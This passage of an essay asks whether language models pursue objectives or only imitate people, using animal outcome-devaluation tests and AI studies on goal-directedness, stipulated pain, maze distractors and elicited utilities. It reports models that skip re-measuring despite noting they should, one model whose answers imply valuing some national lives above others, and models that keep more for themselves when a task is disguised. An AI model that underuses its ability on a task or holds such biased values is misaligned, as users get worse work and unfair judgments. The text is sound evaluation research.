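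Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend inferring mental states from behavior more directly. They argue that we should attribute consciousness to a system when doing so helps explain and predict its behavior, as psychologists already do with people. They write about consciousness, but the principle covers any hidden process, including an objective.

They also reply to the philosopher Ned Block's famous objection, which imagines a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up a stored answer to every possible question. They point out that no one could build such a machine, so a scientist who gets prompt and sensible answers may infer intelligence. That reply doesn't help with inferring objectives, because imitators such as Maia are easy to build and don't need a table of every possible position.

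In an earlier version, *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, Palminteri and Wu set out the inference with Bayes' rule and suggest that people may need more behavioral evidence from machines because people start with lower expectations of them. If starting beliefs were the only difference, good evidence would soon overcome it. A starting belief of 1% would rise to 88% after three independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. With a ratio of 1.06, the same rise would take more than a hundred independent matches. Training on human data therefore matters mainly because it makes each match weaker evidence, whatever the starting belief.

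Their principle can still be useful for deciding whether to attribute a human objective to a model. It would support the attribution if the objective predicted the model's choices better than imitation does, for instance once the prize has become worthless.

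## Tests that separate copying a choice from pursuing an outcome

A test can distinguish imitation from a shared objective only if the two explanations predict different choices. The experimenter therefore has to change the situation so that the usual human choice no longer produces the outcome people wanted. Psychologists who study rats faced the same problem and found a way to do this more than forty years ago.

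### Lever pressing after the food turns bad

A rat in a box presses a lever and gets a food pellet. It may press because it wants the pellet, or because earlier pellets have built up a habit of pressing whenever it is in the box. Either cause can produce the same rate of pressing. *Place vs. Response Learning* credits Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, among others, with introducing, in the 1980s, a test called *outcome devaluation* that distinguishes the two causes.

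*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the design. After rats have learned to press a lever for food pellets, experimenters give one group the pellets without the lever, then inject the rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, so they come to reject the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. Rats that were pressing to get the pellets now press less than the controls, while rats that were pressing out of habit keep pressing, even though they would refuse to eat the pellets.

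The experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because even a habit weakens when each press brings something unpleasant. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, devaluation did not reduce one group's pressing while the lever delivered nothing, but those rats pressed less once it delivered the pellets again. If a rat presses less before any pellet arrives, it has combined two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

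The training schedule can affect whether a rat passes the devaluation test. Bouton's group trained rats to press for food during a tone. When only about half the tones brought food, devaluation still reduced pressing after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought food, a habit developed. Failing the test therefore shows only that a rat's pressing no longer depends on wanting the food, and the rat may have pressed for food earlier. The devaluation may also have been too weak, a criticism that *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* makes of most studies that found no effect. Habits are hard to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce them through long practice.

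### The same test with banknotes

In this example, people repeatedly choose between 3,000 in blue banknotes and 2,000 in red ones, and everyone takes the blue notes. Then they learn that shops have stopped accepting blue notes. The table shows the next choice, before anyone has tried to spend a blue note.

| Chooser | Choice after the news | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Person who wants money to spend | Red | Blue notes no longer buy anything |
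| Clone with no record of notes losing their value | Probably blue | People in its records took blue |
| Clone with records of people reacting to such news | Red | People in its records switched |
| Program that plans to maximize what it can buy | Red | It pursues the same outcome as the person |
| Program that plans to maximize the number printed on its notes | Blue | 3,000 is still more than 2,000 |

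We can't be sure from the choice of notes whether a chooser has an objective. A well-informed clone takes the red notes without having one, and the last program takes the blue notes while pursuing an outcome that people don't care about.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn the idea behind devaluation into a definition. An agent, they propose, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

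0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only 25% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about either change should go left. If both changes happen together it should go right again, which a mouse with a fixed habit would also do, so that combination tests nothing.

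By this definition, a policy learned from reward is usually not an agent once training stops, because it can no longer adapt. Kenton and colleagues count the policy and its training process together as the agent, since retraining in the changed world would produce a different policy. This approach works badly for clones, because a new clone trained on people's choices in the changed world would differ from the old one only if the people had adapted. A test for imitation therefore has to apply to the finished model, which may still be able to adapt to information in its prompt.

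MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much assuming a particular goal helps to predict a system's choices. They predict the choices from that goal with a softmax rule, adjust the rule's sensitivity to get the best predictions, and measure the improvement in average log-probability over guessing. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictions average −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always avoids it. In a small simulated world, the score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

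The score depends only on the policy and the environment, so an exact clone of the first mouse also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that a goal can predict behavior well in familiar conditions only because it correlates with the true goal there. They suggest changing the environment to tell the two goals apart, as Kenton and colleagues do.

A low score on a task can mean too little ability rather than too little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as

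(result achieved − result of random choices) / (result at full ability − result of random choices)

Everitt and colleagues scored models on how much of their ability they used in a task. If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm and a model using its full ability would build one of 18 cm, a model that builds one of 17 cm scores 2/3. They estimated full ability by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower and could measure each block as often as they liked with an inaccurate ruler. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a similar task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

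Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the measure covers only goals stated in the prompt. The measure also can't detect imitation, because an imitating model would score well if it copied conscientious workers and badly if it copied people who take one measurement and don't check it.

### A well-read imitator also passes

Novels, histories and economics textbooks describe people refusing money that has lost its value. A language model that imitates these texts well will therefore take the red notes, which still have value, just as a model that pursued money it could spend would.

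Experiments with imaginary pain have the same weakness. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told nine models to maximize their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then added that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild, but mostly chose a lower number once it passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. When the researchers instead attached pleasure to choosing 2, GPT-4o and Command R+ chose 2 if the pleasure was strong enough, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept choosing 3.

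Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* (January 2025) traces this test to research in which hermit crabs endured stronger shocks before leaving a good shell than a poor one. The test gave the models only a sentence about pain, and some reacted oddly to its wording. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". When the pain was excruciating, Claude 3 Opus chose 1 in 46 of 50 runs, although 2 would also have avoided the pain and earned an extra point.

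Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models misread the order of the words on the scale, and that safety training explains why some avoided even mild pain. They leave open whether a model's representation of pain motivates it or only helps it mimic people. Jonathan Birch, a member of the team, told Scientific American that scientists can't yet know why the models behave as they do.

### Making the familiar choice the wrong one

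One way to separate copying from pursuing an outcome is to use outcomes and rules that the training data don't cover. In the new situation, following a familiar habit has to lead to a worse outcome. Inventing a currency is not enough, because a model can apply the general pattern that people stop choosing things that lose their value.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that comes close to this. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time through mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. People who play such games usually pick up keys, so imitating them would favor a detour to the key, even though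 ignoring it is the more efficient way to reach the goal.

The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, but it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The goal evidently determined most of the model's moves, but the key had some influence. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor. They don't trace its influence to human players, so that explanation is a guess.

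Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference to performance, which is evidence that the model was not just repeating memorized moves. The researchers could also decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its mistakes may have been sensible moves on an inaccurate map. As with the clone that Lampinen and colleagues trained, the model's goal was supplied from outside and lasted only for the task.

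### Leaving human reactions out of training

Developers could also remove examples of the relevant human behavior from the training data. For the banknote test, they would delete every passage in which people react to something losing its value, but keep passages that explain what money is for. They would train a second model on the original data with the same amount of text deleted at random. If both models took the red notes, copied reactions could not be the whole explanation, because the first model would have had to work out the answer from what money does.

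None of the models described so far comes close to this. TypewriterLM's training text stops in 1913, but that cutoff doesn't exclude the many nineteenth-century stories about bad debts and failed banks. Arithmetic-GPT only completes equations. Reactions to lost value are also hard to filter out, because even a sentence about pouring away sour milk contains one. If the filtered model failed, it might have lost knowledge it needed, so the failure wouldn't show that it had no objective.

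### Interfering with an internal value signal

A third approach is to find a signal inside the model that tracks how good an outcome is, change it, and see whether the choices follow. In reinforcement learning, the usual signal is the *temporal-difference error*, which extends the comparison between received and expected reward to include what comes later:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value expected)

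where γ is the discount on later rewards. A positive error means that things are turning out better than expected, even if no reward has arrived yet.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simplified two-step game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward, and it was told to get as much reward as possible. A program that learns long-run values predicted the model's choices better than one that considers only immediate rewards, with total negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864 respectively (lower is better). A program that repeats earlier actions did far worse, at 5,745, so the model was not simply repeating its earlier actions.

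The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks of layers, correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Setting it to zero made Llama earn less and choose less like the value-learning program. Setting a feature unrelated to the error to zero did not make Llama's choices less like the program's.

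A value-like signal inside Llama therefore affects its choices, although it was originally trained only to predict text. But two further experiments make it doubtful that the signal reflects a goal of Llama's own. In one, Llama was given the moves of another program that was learning to cross a grid, and predicted what that program would do next. It predicted better when the text gave the program's true rewards than when Demircan and colleagues had randomized them, and switching off error-like features made its predictions worse. In the other, Llama predicted the next item in a sequence that involved no rewards, and switching off an error-like feature cut its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Llama evidently uses similar features to seek rewards when asked, to predict another program that seeks them, and to learn which items follow which in a sequence.

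Disabling a signal is also a weaker test than redirecting it, because disabling it can disrupt a model's choices without showing what outcome, if any, the model was pursuing. A stronger test would be to attach a high value to an outcome the experimenter picks and see whether the model finds new ways to reach it. Gilg and colleagues came closer to this when they steered Gemma's choices between tasks.

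### Whether coherent preferences show an objective

Another line of research looks for objectives in the consistency of a model's answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models say which of two outcomes they preferred, over many pairs, and fitted each outcome with an average worth μ and a spread σ, so that

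P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better this formula fitted its answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle that no ranking could fit. Random answers would produce cycles in 25%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems that go beyond parroting.

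The low rate of cycles is evidence that the model doesn't draw each answer from a different writer, at least where writers disagree. But a model that imitates one consistent character would also produce few cycles. More capable models had more similar preferences, as we would expect if they were imitating their training data. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this similarity to overlap in that data. The answers show a stable ranking, but because no choice had consequences, they don't show that the model would act to bring about what it ranks highly.

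GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is harder to explain as imitation, because hardly any writer would put forward that view, though associations spread across the training text might still produce it indirectly.

Other researchers doubt that such preferences are stable. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who challenge the reliability of current evaluation methods, and Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), who found that context changes how strongly models react to losses. In their own experiments, mostly on open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, Cook and colleagues asked models to divide a sum between themselves and someone else. Most split it about equally, but the models kept more for themselves when the researchers disguised the task, for example as a currency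 exchange.

A stable preference for equal shares should persist when the wording changes. But the disguise also hid the social side of the task, and people might also keep more for themselves if they didn't realize that someone else would lose out. Some models' written reasoning mentioned the economics literature, so they may have recognized the original game and given the textbook answer. Cook and colleagues conclude that the preferences are structured but easy to shift, and less stable in a job-search task with a series of decisions.

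### Finding out which outcome it is

Even a convincing pass shows only that a model pursues some outcome, not which one. A model that drops the blue notes might be pursuing purchasing power, the user's approval, or a high rating from whoever grades its answers, since favoring the red notes usually helps with all three.

Animal researchers deal with this by devaluing one outcome at a time. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavor of liquid food. Before each test, the researchers let them fill up on either that flavor or another. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had earned by pressing than after filling up on the other. Since they had eaten about the same amount both times, a full stomach couldn't explain the difference.

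For the banknotes, the experimenter could make the blue notes worthless while the user clearly hopes the model will take them, and in another run keep the blue notes good while the user hopes for red. A model pursuing spending money would take red in the first run and blue in the second, and a model pursuing approval would do the reverse. People would need to take the same test, because they also try to please experimenters. If both the model and the people stopped making a choice when the same outcome lost its value, but kept making it when other outcomes lost theirs, the result would support the shared-objective explanation, since the test could have counted against it. The result would count against the imitation explanation only if the training data had not already shown how people choose in such cases.
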